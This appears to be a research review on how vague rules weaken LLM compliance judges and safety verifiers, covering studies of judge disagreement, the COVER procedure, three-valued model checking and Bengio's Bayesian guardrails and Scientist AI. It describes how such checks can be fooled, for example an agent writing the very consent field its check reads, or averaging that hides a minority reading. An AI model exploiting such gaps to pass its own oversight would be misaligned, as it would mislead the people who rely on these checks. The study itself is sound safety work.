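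Rhodes collected 832 predicates from six sources and had Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each label every predicate as "decidable" or "judgment". The correct label is uncontroversial for two of the sources, IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can verify, and MT-Bench, which contains open-ended tasks whose answers need judging. The other predicates come from the EU AI Act, guidance by the American brokerage regulator FINRA, the rules of a deployed AI agent that handles credit, and a synthetic set. Rhodes repeated the labelling with different instructions and reworded predicates, which brought the total to about 22,000 labels.

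Rhodes measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two labellers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, given how often each uses each label. On the uncontroversial predicates, kappa was between 0.92 and 0.99 for every pair of models. On the 231 predicates from the AI Act and FINRA, it was between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o labelled 41 of those predicates decidable, while Llama labelled 145 decidable. The models were not unanimous on 65% of the AI Act predicates and 52% of the FINRA ones.

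The models also erred in different directions. The table gives over-claiming as a share of the predicates that need judgement, and under-claiming as a share of those that code can settle. Some figures are calculated from the precision and coverage that Rhodes reports.

| Model | Over-claiming on regulations | Under-claiming on regulations | Over-claiming on agent rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |
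| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so a developer can't assume that a model that is cautious on one set of rules will be cautious on another. Every model over-claimed more on the agent's rules than on the regulations. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name database fields. For example, one rule forbids the agent to set a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent itself writes to that field, so looking it up doesn't establish whether the customer consented.

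Errors in different directions partly cancel out if a developer accepts only the predicates that all four models call decidable. On regulations, 97% of those predicates were decidable, but they made up only a fifth of all decidable predicates. On the agent's rules, where the models all called too many predicates decidable, 83% of the accepted predicates were decidable.

These results need some caution because Rhodes is the sole author and works at a company, Confidential Core AI. A language model also assigned the "correct" labels for the regulations, so the error rates there measure disagreement with another model, though the kappa figures don't depend on those labels. In a smaller test, one person labelled 53 complete FINRA rules. Kappa was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, but every model leaned towards under-claiming. Rhodes attributes the difference to the use of whole rules, which code can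 seldom settle.

The over-claiming rates for the agent's rules are calculated from only 24 predicates. The rule-set marks 20 of these as needing both a fixed check and judgement, and Rhodes counts them as judgement. If Rhodes counted them as decidable instead, only four predicates would remain for calculating the rates.

The four models are also old. Rhodes later added a newer one, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 that reasons before it answers. It over-claimed more than any of the four, at 41% on regulations and 92% on the agent's rules. This suggests reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem, but a small model is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

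### Testing the check instead of asking for a label

Rhodes first tried to avoid relying on labels by testing the code. For each predicate, one language model wrote the check that the predicate seemed to call for, and another acted as a reference judge and decided the same cases. If the check and the judge agreed on every test case, the method accepted the predicate as decidable.

The method worked badly. It accepted 43 of 173 predicates from the AI Act, and 79% of those 43 were decidable. But the judge had given 16 of the 43 the same verdict in every case, which a check can match by always returning one answer. Of the other 27, 67% were decidable, barely more than the 62% among all predicates on which the judge's verdicts varied.

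Suppose a disclosure must be "adequate", and the check looks for the word "risk". A judge that relies on the same word will always agree with the check, even though deciding adequacy still takes judgement. Rhodes concludes that agreement with the judge measures how well code can reproduce the judge's verdicts, not whether the predicate is decidable. As agreement in the first set of cases rose, agreement in a second set rose from 30% to 77%, while the decidable share showed no steady trend. Rhodes's claim that this share didn't move at all is too strong. It was 56% in the lowest group and 79% in the highest, although the constant verdicts account for much of the 79%.

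Rhodes therefore proposes a procedure called COVER, short for "corroborate then verify". A panel of models nominates the predicates that all of its members call decidable. (If the budget allows, the procedure tries the others afterwards.) A model then writes a check for each, which consists of named facts to extract from the record of the agent's action and a rule for combining them. The check has to pass four tests:

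- **Structure.** The check must do more than hand the whole question back to the model that extracts the facts.
- **Groundedness.** The facts must come from fields that the agent cannot write.
- **Sensitivity.** Changing one of the facts must be able to change the verdict.
- **Invariance.** The verdict must stay the same when neutral wording is added around the record.

The check on "customer_consent_logged" fails the groundedness test. A check that passes all four tests replaces the judge for its predicate, and the judge evaluates every other predicate.

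Rhodes tested COVER on the 73 predicates from the credit agent's rules, using 36 invented records of the agent's actions. COVER accepted 20 predicates, three of them wrongly, while the panel's unanimous vote alone had accepted 41, seven of them wrongly. COVER was only slightly more precise, at 85% against 83%. It found about 35% of the decidable predicates and would avoid 27% of the calls to a judge, compared with 69% and 56% for the vote. Rhodes had hoped COVER would beat the vote's precision while avoiding a similar share of calls, and reports that it did not.

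COVER would also accept the warehouse's hidden interpretation of "obstructed". A check that labels the exit "obstructed" when it is narrower than 80 cm passes all four tests, although nobody has decided that the word means 80 cm. The check makes a real comparison, uses a width that the robot's planner cannot write (if a separate sensor supplies it), responds when the width changes, and ignores the wording of the record. Rhodes acknowledges that the procedure cannot establish whether a check means the same as its predicate. One of the agent's obligations had three clauses, and its check covered only one. Another check treated whether the agent "gave restructuring advice" as a fact to be extracted, which left the whole judgement to the extracting model. That model gave the same answer all five times, so repeating the extraction did not expose the problem.

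### Disagreement over Anthropic's principles

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how differently language models apply the same rule when judging compliance. They took 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and rephrased each as a requirement, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then answered yes or no to whether each chatbot response met each requirement. The responses came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

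Their measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy. If a share p of the judges answers yes, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With five judges, the entropy of the verdicts is 0 when they are unanimous, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. He and colleagues average this entropy over all the conversations to get one figure per rule.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, on the rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. They disagreed in 86% of conversations on the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

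Part of this disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies at all. When a chatbot gives someone a recipe, one judge may say that the response fails to recognise a right to equality, while another says that it complies because nothing in it conflicts with the rule. The judges could not answer "not applicable". Adding that option might remove much of the disagreement, but it wouldn't make "fair treatment" any clearer. He and colleagues point out that training methods based on constitutions don't check whether a rule is relevant to the situation.

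They first tried to reduce disagreement by telling the judges how to interpret the rule. They adapted 12 strategies from the principles American courts use to read statutes. "Narrow" keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, "Broad" follows the rule's purpose, and "Negative Implication" treats anything missing from a list as outside the rule. The table gives the average entropy over 5,000 conversations for the five most contested rules, first without a strategy and then with the strategies that produced the least and the most disagreement.

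| The response must... | No strategy | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (Negative Implication) | 0.79 (Narrow) |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (Surplus Meaning) | 0.71 (three strategies) |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (Negative Implication) | 0.67 (Omitted Case) |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (Broad, Harmonization) | 0.55 (Negative Implication) |
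| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (Harmonization) | 0.57 (Consistent Usage) |

The best strategy reduced entropy by a quarter to a third. A developer who had to choose a strategy in advance would usually get a smaller reduction, since no strategy was best for every rule. Negative Implication worked best for two rules and worst for another. Two of the rules also had a strategy that slightly increased disagreement.

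Greater agreement doesn't show that a strategy is right. On the rule about assumptions, Narrow reduced entropy from 0.59 to 0.47 and Broad to 0.40. Both made the judges more consistent, although the two strategies often lead to opposite verdicts on the same response. Choosing Broad because it produces more agreement would mean deciding what the rule means for a reason unrelated to what its writers wanted.

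A developer who specifies no strategy still gets an interpretation, and it may change with the rule or the model. In cases where Narrow and Broad gave opposite verdicts, He and colleagues checked which one matched the verdict a model gave without instructions. All five models leaned towards Broad on average, though on some rules most of them leaned towards Narrow.

### Rewriting a rule to remove disagreement

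The other remedy that He and colleagues tested was to change the rule. A single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, applied each rule under all 12 strategies, giving 12 verdicts per response. A smaller model then proposed new wordings. In one version, it saw examples of difficult cases, and the program kept the wording with the lowest entropy. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded the smaller model for lowering entropy while staying close to the original text.

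Rewording the rules had a much larger effect than the strategies. For the five rules tested, the best acceptable rewording cut average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. One dissent among 12 verdicts gives an entropy of 0.41, so an average of 0.03 is equivalent to one dissent in about every 14 conversations. These figures measure how consistent one model is under different instructions, so they don't show that five different models would agree on how to apply the new wording.

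One of the original rules required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version says that a response must not "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. A recipe arguably breaks the old rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly satisfies the new one. The new wording makes clear that a response can comply without mentioning these subjects. Anthropic may well have intended this, but the method selected the wording because it reduced disagreement.

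Seven people compared the new rules with the originals. Most thought the new torture rule kept its meaning, and its average score was 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. They gave lower scores to the rewordings produced by prompting alone. One of these replaced a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity with a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". This wording was presumably kept because people can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. He and colleagues conclude that people should review the new rules, and they acknowledge that lower entropy doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent.

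A reviewer may notice a change in a policy's meaning more easily in an example than in the policy's text. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to write short scenarios that comply with one version of a policy but violate another. The recipe would be such a scenario for the torture rule.

### Conflict cases for OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, is much longer than Anthropic's principles and contains worked examples, so it might leave judges less room to disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested the spec with requests that force a model to choose between two values.

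They began with 3,307 values that Anthropic researchers had identified in Claude's conversations with users. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had three language models write a request for each pair that put the two values in conflict. One request asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The models also wrote variants in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.

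Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and an automated step placed the 12 answers on that scale. Zhang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each of the request's two values and used the larger one to measure disagreement. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial differences across most of the models.

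Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the answers from OpenAI's five models. Each judge received the whole Model Spec, the request and the answer, and chose "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, though judges that flagged answers at random at those rates would agree on a little over half. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges, was 0.42.

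The main results depend on how many judges must flag an answer for it to count as problematic. Zhang and colleagues counted how often all five OpenAI models gave a problematic answer to the same request. Among requests where the models differed most, this happened 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to flag each answer, but 49.4% of the time if one judge was enough. A company that used these judges to enforce its rules would have to choose one of these thresholds, and the choice would change how strictly the rules applied.

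All five answers were problematic, by the majority count, for only 0.7% of the requests on which the models differed least. Zhang and colleagues infer that strong differences between models point to faults in the Model Spec. If five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. Such requests are worth investigating, but the judges may also have been too strict, and five models from one company may share a fault.

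Some of the disagreements look like disputes about meaning. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied an otherwise conventional list of topics. The judge model o3 found the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories violated the requirement of factual accuracy. Competent people could also disagree about whether an omission can make a curriculum inaccurate.

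Another example is less convincing. A user asked for a bank's method of assessing loans, and the chatbot replied that it had no access to the real method and gave a simplified educational example. Claude rated the reply as compliant, but o3 rated it as a violation for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. Explaining how lenders assess applicants is hard to classify as financial advice, so o3 may have misapplied the rule. Zhang and colleagues report that they checked the disagreements and that most came from different interpretations, not mistakes. A blind review by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The team also designed the requests to create conflicts, so a kappa of 0.42 is weak evidence of how well the models would agree on ordinary conversations.

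### Disagreement, ambiguity and error

Testing whether unstable verdicts come from unclear cases requires a way to identify unclear cases without relying on the judges. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used records of AI agents' actions that people had given both a strict and a lenient label. They classified a record as ambiguous if the two labels differed and as clear if they matched. They then reworded the safety policy in ways that three annotators certified as preserving its meaning, and counted how often the judges' verdicts changed.

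For the four inexpensive judges in the main test, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewording the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that changed when the same prompt was rerun. Moving an exception from the middle of the policy to a section at the front had the largest effect on three of the four. Between 18% and 43% of all changes occurred in clear cases where the rewording kept the policy's meaning, so they can't be due to ambiguity, at least as the human labels define it.

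A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better. Rewording the policy caused no more changes than running the same prompt again, though 31% of the changes under a reworded policy were on clear cases. These percentages would probably be higher in practice, because Weng and colleagues chose equal numbers of clear and ambiguous records from this set, in which only about 10% are ambiguous.

When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of the judges' verdicts changed, almost always from unsafe to safe. So the judges did respond to the meaning of the policy, but they also responded to details of its wording that should have made no difference.

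*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that judges' verdicts when applying a whole set of rules at once were inconsistent with their verdicts when applying the same rules separately. He and colleagues gave their judges one rule at a time, whereas Zhang and colleagues supplied the entire Model Spec. Some of the disagreement in each study may therefore reflect how the researchers presented the rules.

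In He and colleagues' results, which rule looks most "ambiguous" also depends on whether one compares different models or one model under different strategies. The five models disagreed most about the equality rule, but Qwen2.5-32B's verdicts on it varied less across the 12 strategies than its verdicts on any of the other 55 rules. The five models disagreed about the torture rule in only 24% of conversations, one of the lowest figures, yet Qwen's verdicts on it varied more across the strategies than on all but two other rules. A team that compared models to choose which rules to redraft would start with the equality rule and might never get to the torture rule.

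Rhodes argues that the disagreement in his experiment reflects a fault in the models, not ambiguity. He points out that the models gave confident and opposite answers, but his instructions forbade hedging, so a model that found a predicate borderline still had to choose a label. He also points out that some models changed their own answers when he reworded a predicate. In one test, Claude Opus did so for 33% of the contested predicates and 5% of the clear ones. Borderline predicates would also produce this pattern, since a small change in wording can change a close decision. Rhodes concedes that some of the contested predicates have no correct label, and says that this is a further reason not to rely on one model's answer.

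### Agreement and correctness

If models disagree because their instructions are too brief, more detailed instructions should make them more consistent and more accurate. Rhodes tested this by adding a four-step procedure, rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples to the instructions. The share of AI Act predicates on which the models did not all agree fell from 65% to 34%.

Under the new instructions, the models agreed unanimously on 71 predicates from the AI Act and FINRA that they had previously disputed. Their answers matched the reference label for 58% of these predicates. That was slightly better than the majority vote under the old instructions, which had matched 49%, but worse than a program that always answered "decidable", which would have matched 75%. Most of the errors were under-claims, so the models had become consistent largely by sending more predicates to a judge.

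Rhodes then replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones. The models agreed unanimously on a somewhat different set of predicates, and 76% of their answers matched the reference labels. A language model produced those labels, and some may be wrong, so the difference between the percentages matters more than their exact values. Two reasonable sets of examples produced agreement of very different quality, and a developer who looked only at how often the models agreed could not have told which set was better.

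*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had people and language models mark essays from the Thai bar examination. In one case examined closely, all six markers noticed the same missing legal citation, but the marking rules didn't say which grade such an answer should get. One human examiner put it in a low band and two put it in a high band.

The examiners split the same way on all three disputed essays for that question. The first kept to the strict reading and the other two to the generous one. The study concludes that the marking rules, rather than the markers, caused the variation. This is better evidence of ambiguity than a low kappa, because the markers agreed on the facts and each applied one reading consistently.

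The three models agreed on every one of those essays, each time choosing a middle band that none of the three examiners had chosen. A developer who consulted only the models would have seen no sign of a dispute. Comparing the models with a human examiner would not have settled which grade was right either, because the marking rules allowed both the strict examiner's marks and the generous ones'. The models' measured agreement with the "correct" marks would depend on which examiner had supplied them.

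## Safety checks that keep several readings open

The Thai examiners had to give each essay a single grade, so each settled on one reading of the marking rules. A verifier doesn't have to choose one, because Definition 3.1 allows a set of safety specifications, or a probability distribution over them, in place of a single specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several because adequate specifications are hard to write, and they mention that a learning process could produce the distribution. The notation in their appendix covers only one specification, which leaves open how a verifier should combine the results of several.

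A verifier with several readings of "obstructed" could approve a plan only if the plan passes under every reading. It could instead average the risk over the readings and compare the average with the limit, or return a third verdict, "undecided", when the readings disagree. For the pallets beside the emergency exit, the first method would reject the plan, the second would approve it, and the third would return "undecided".

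### Three cut-offs for the same exit

The forecast (a mean of 110 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm) and the 1% limit stay the same, but the verifier now has three weighted cut-offs for "obstructed". The weights might come from asking staff where they would set the cut-off.

| "Obstructed" means a width under | Weight | Risk of obstruction | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 0.70 | 0.13% | 0.094% |
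| 85 cm | 0.28 | 0.62% | 0.174% |
| 100 cm | 0.02 | 15.9% | 0.317% |

The average risk is 0.59%, so a verifier that uses the average approves the plan. A verifier that requires the plan to pass under every reading rejects it, because the risk is 15.9% under the 100 cm reading. A verifier with a third verdict returns "undecided", because the plan passes under two readings and fails under one.

Averaging hides the minority reading. The certificate would give a risk of 0.59% without showing that more than half of it comes from the 100 cm reading, which has a weight of only 2%. Over a thousand shifts, the average implies about six obstructed exits, but someone who uses the 100 cm cut-off would find about 159, and someone who uses 80 cm would find about one. The verdict also depends on weights that are hard to set precisely. If the weight of the 100 cm reading rose to 5%, and the other two readings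 kept their proportions, the average would be 1.05% and would fail the verifier's check.

Averaging makes more sense when the weights describe facts. Suppose everyone agrees on what "obstructed" means, but 70% of the robots in a large fleet have new steering, 28% have worn steering and 2% have faulty steering, with the same three risks. The exits would be obstructed in 0.59% of shifts across the fleet, and anyone could check this by counting those shifts. If the weights described readings instead, people would first have to agree on which shifts to count. A verifier can average over uncertain facts within each reading and keep the results for each reading separate. The forecast for the doorway already averages over the ways the robot might park.

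### Fine's rule for vague sentences

Philosophers worked out the logic of "true under every reading" long before anyone proposed a gatekeeper. *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) defends supervaluationism, a theory of vague sentences. A precisification is an admissible way of making a vague word exact. On this theory, a vague sentence is true if it is true under every precisification, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. A separate document, titled *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, describes a version of the theory for a proof-checking program. It treats each precisification of a gradable adjective as a threshold, like the cut-offs in the warehouse.

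"A 70 cm gap obstructs the exit" is true under all three cut-offs. "A 92 cm gap obstructs the exit" is neither true nor false, because it is true only under the 100 cm cut-off. But "if a 92 cm gap obstructs the exit, so does an 88 cm gap" is true under all three, even though each half on its own is neither true nor false. The theory gets this right because it applies the same cut-off to both halves.

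When a rule relies on the same vague distinction twice, a verifier may be able to approve an action without settling where the line falls. Suppose a robot may shut down for the night if the exit is clear, or if the exit is obstructed but a second exit is open. Tonight the gap is 92 cm, which counts as clear under some cut-offs and obstructed under others. Because the second exit is open, the robot may shut down under every cut-off. A verifier that stopped when it couldn't establish whether the exit was clear would keep the robot running unnecessarily.

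A gatekeeper that can only approve or refuse has to refuse plans that fail under only some readings as well as plans that fail under all of them. A plan that fails under every reading needs changing, but one that fails only under the 100 cm reading could go ahead if someone with authority decided that 85 cm was enough.

### Model checking with a third truth value

Software engineers have used a third truth value for a different purpose. In model checking, a program tests whether a formula holds across the states of a model. Some models are too large to explore completely, so Bruns and Godefroid, in *Generalized Model Checking*, let the labelling function return true, false or unknown. They rank unknown between false and true. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" leaves unknown unchanged. "The exit is clear and the alarm works" is therefore false if the alarm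 is broken, even if nobody knows whether the exit is clear.

An ordinary checker, which handles only true and false, can work out these verdicts in two runs. The pessimistic run treats every unknown label as false, and the optimistic run treats them all as true. The verdict is true if the formula holds in the pessimistic run, false if it fails in the optimistic run, and unknown otherwise. Two runs take about twice as long as one, so the method scales as well as ordinary model checking.

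This works only if the formula contains no negations, so "obstructed" and "clear" need separate labels. In the pessimistic run, a 92 cm gap then counts as neither. This is useful in the warehouse, where parking requires a clear exit and moving employees' belongings requires an obstructed one. The pessimistic run allows neither action at that width.

However, the method returns "unknown" more often than it should. Under the shutdown rule, "the exit is clear" is unknown at 92 cm, and so is "the exit is obstructed and the second exit is open". Joining them with "or" gives unknown again, even though the rule permits the robot to shut down whether the exit counts as clear or obstructed. Bruns and Godefroid discuss the simplest case, "p or not p", and define a "thorough" verdict that avoids the problem. Under this verdict, a formula is true if it holds in every completion of the model, meaning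 every way of replacing the unknowns with true or false, and false if it fails in every completion. This is Fine's rule with completions in place of precisifications. Bruns and Godefroid show that the thorough verdict takes more computing.

But a completion may not match any reading of the rule, because it can fill in each unknown label independently. It may count a 92 cm gap as obstructed and an 88 cm gap as clear, which nobody would do. The thorough method could therefore return "unknown" for a question that all three cut-offs answer the same way. Running an ordinary checker once for each cut-off avoids this. Three runs take little compute, but a rule-book with twelve vague words and three independent readings of each would need 531,441 runs, one for each combination.

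For Bruns and Godefroid, "unknown" also means that the model lacks information, whereas at 92 cm the meaning of the word is unclear. A useful verifier would report which problem it had found, and it could also give an example. *From model checking to a temporal proof for partial models* (Bernasconi, Menghi and colleagues) describes a checker that accompanies each "maybe" with a behaviour that possibly violates the property. For the exit, that might be a shift during which the gap shrinks to 92 cm, which the safety officer could consider without reading a formula.

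### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail for a system that learns its world model from data. The system keeps many theories, each a candidate world model that predicts observations and gives the probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which Bayes' rule raises or lowers according to how well the theory predicted the data. The updated weight is called the posterior.

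When one of several theories is right but nobody knows which, a guardrail could average their risk predictions, but the wrong theories may then outweigh the right one. The highest prediction can't be lower than the right theory's, so a guardrail that uses it won't underestimate the risk. But a large enough set of theories will include one under which every action is dangerous, so the guardrail needs a way to drop implausible theories while keeping the right one.

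Their main bound ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at all times and for every action:

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory kept.

This requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory. The bound works because data that the true theory generates rarely counts heavily against it. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the true theory starts with a weight of 0.02 and δ is 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that its weight never falls below 0.002, so any α below 0.002 will keep it in the set with at least that probability.

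The most important assumption is that one of the theories is true and has a prior weight above zero. A related bound applies when the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. Its limit is the probability of harm under the theory for which the posterior multiplied by the probability of harm is largest. This bound also assumes that no two theories predict the same observations, and it holds only after enough data, though the proof doesn't specify how much. Bengio and colleagues call the assumption that observations are independent and come from the same distribution unrealistic, and they leave open how to compute the posteriors efficiently.

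### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average reward is the number of present features that appear on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and the agent starts by treating them all as equally likely. It tends to choose arms with high expected rewards. If any single reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so pursuing a high reward conflicts with staying safe. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 pulls. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit.

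They ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail:

| How the guardrail estimated the risk | Result |
|---|---|
| From the true theory, which a real system wouldn't know | Almost no explosions with a strict limit, but many with a limit of 10% per pull |
| By averaging over all the theories | No explosions with a strict limit, frequent ones with a looser limit, and generally less reward than with the true theory |
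| Main bound, α close to 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it blocked almost every arm |
| Main bound, α close to 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely blocked an arm |
| Main bound, α in between | Roughly similar to averaging |
| Bound for independent observations | About as cautious as the main bound with a small α |

These results are discouraging for the main bound. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a guarantee that holds 90% of the time requires an α below about 0.0001, and the guardrail blocked almost everything at values that small. At values of α that left the agent some freedom, the theorem guaranteed little or nothing, and averaging did about as well as the guardrail. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

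### Whether the theories disagree about "harm"

In the experiment, the theories differ only in what they predict will happen. Harm always means a reward above the same threshold, and the agent is uncertain only about which features produce reward. The good results for averaging are therefore evidence of how it handles uncertainty about facts, but they don't show how it would handle a vague word.

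The mathematics is more general, because harm can be any yes-or-no event whose probability depends on the theory, the action and the data. Two theories could therefore predict the same widths but use different cut-offs for "obstructed". Bengio and colleagues point out that a system with a range of beliefs about how to interpret its specification would avoid committing to a wrong interpretation. They assume that the posterior reflects any ambiguity in "harm", but they focus on the bounds and do not say how to turn a rule in ordinary language into an event with a probability.

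The three cut-offs can serve as three theories. The 100 cm theory has the largest product of weight and risk, so a guardrail based on the bound for independent observations would use that theory's 15.9% risk and refuse the plan. Under the main bound, α determines whether this minority reading counts. If α is 0.01, the guardrail keeps the 100 cm theory and refuses the plan. If α is 0.05, it drops that theory and approves the plan, because the highest remaining risk is 0.62%.

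More measurements of the doorway wouldn't help either. All three theories predict the same widths, so their weights would stay at 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. Their identical predictions also break the assumption that no two theories predict the same observations. The paper contains one comparable case, in which harm counts when it occurs under one theory and when somebody records it under another. As long as the records are accurate, the ratio between the two weights never changes. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping both theories in the set, so that the system can avoid tampering with the records if tampering is harmful under the first theory.

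The weights would change if the data included inspectors' verdicts on particular widths. This would work well for finding the inspectors' cut-off if they all use the same one, but could go badly wrong if they disagree. In an example from the paper's appendix, a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, but the only theories considered are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings forever between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other. The same would happen if inspectors were evenly split and a system considered only "most inspectors call 92 cm obstructed" and "most inspectors call it clear". Adding a theory that predicts an even split would solve the statistical problem, but that theory would only describe the inspectors' verdicts, which wouldn't settle whether the robot may park there.

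The bound limits the risk under the true theory, but for a borderline width there may be no true cut-off. The method still has some value, because a plan that passes under every reading anyone defends can go ahead whether or not one of those readings is right.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, the main project of Bengio's non-profit LawZero, predicts events without pursuing goals and can act as a guardrail for other AI systems. It is meant to give probabilities instead of definitive answers, which Bengio described as "a sense of humility" in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Canada has since allocated C$150 million to Scientist AI and Germany has announced €100 million, as TVN24 reported in *Wspólny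 projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the safety argument. The predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language that must be either true or false. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so that it learns to explain what people write rather than imitate them. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how likely a proposed answer or action is to cause specified harms. It withholds the answer if the odds of harm exceed those under abstention by more than a set margin, and the system can then switch to a safe fallback.

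The guardrail withholds an answer when the estimated risk is too high, whether the risk comes from a pallet that might slip or from a broad reading of "obstructed". Withholding an answer is therefore different from returning "undecided".

The paper would record a contested statement such as "Red is the best colour" as a claim that somebody made, because everyone can agree that the person said it. Its guarantees of accuracy cover only statements that have a definite truth value. On Fine's account, "the exit is obstructed" has no definite truth value at 92 cm. The predictor could still forecast whether the safety officer would call the exit obstructed, which is a definite fact about her. But the design treats questions about future harm as questions about the world, so that the predictor won't just repeat what people would say. The predictor's probability for a borderline harm therefore falls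 outside the guarantees.

The 2024 bounds looked for a cautious theory, but the 2026 guardrail also uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, with a margin for errors. That probability could hide a minority reading, as the 0.59% did. The predictor's explanation might reveal it, because the predictor can answer by averaging over a small sample of intermediate statements and then list them. If the list included "a gap under 100 cm counts as obstructed", an auditor would see the reading and its probability. But the sample could easily miss the reading. If the system sampled 20 readings in proportion to their weights, it would miss one with a weight of 2% about two-thirds of the time.

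The main theorem in the 2026 paper bounds the chance of a different danger, that training produces a predictor that underestimates serious harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If such predictors are possible, this danger is far more serious than a misread pallet rule. The bound takes the definition of harm as given, so an entirely honest predictor could still use the 80 cm reading. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the predictor's data are good enough to recognise the relevant hazards is a separate question.

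*AI Safety* (2026) describes a wider system in which the predictor estimates benefits, harms and uncertainty before any consequential action, and other, partly independent controls supplement the predictor. Estimating uncertainty separately is a good idea, and the estimate would be more useful if it distinguished uncertainty about a measurement, such as a width, from uncertainty about what a word in the safety rule means.

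### Who chooses the readings

An engineer who lists three cut-offs is still choosing what the rule means. If she leaves out 100 cm, the highest risk is 0.62%, and the verifier approves the plan "under every reading". That certificate may be worse than one based on a single cut-off, because it implies that someone has considered the alternatives. Fine's theory doesn't help her choose the cut-offs, because it applies only after she has decided which precisifications are admissible.

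For widths, people need to agree only on the loosest and strictest cut-offs. The risk rises with the cut-off, so those two determine whether all the readings agree. A manager who favours 80 cm and a safety officer who favours 100 cm can agree that the disputed range is 80 to 100 cm without either changing their mind. They need to agree on weights only if the check averages the readings. Agreeing on a range works less well for readings that have no order, such as "exit" meaning the door or the whole escape route. It also leaves out any reading that nobody at the meeting thought of.

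### Useful actions that a strict reading blocks

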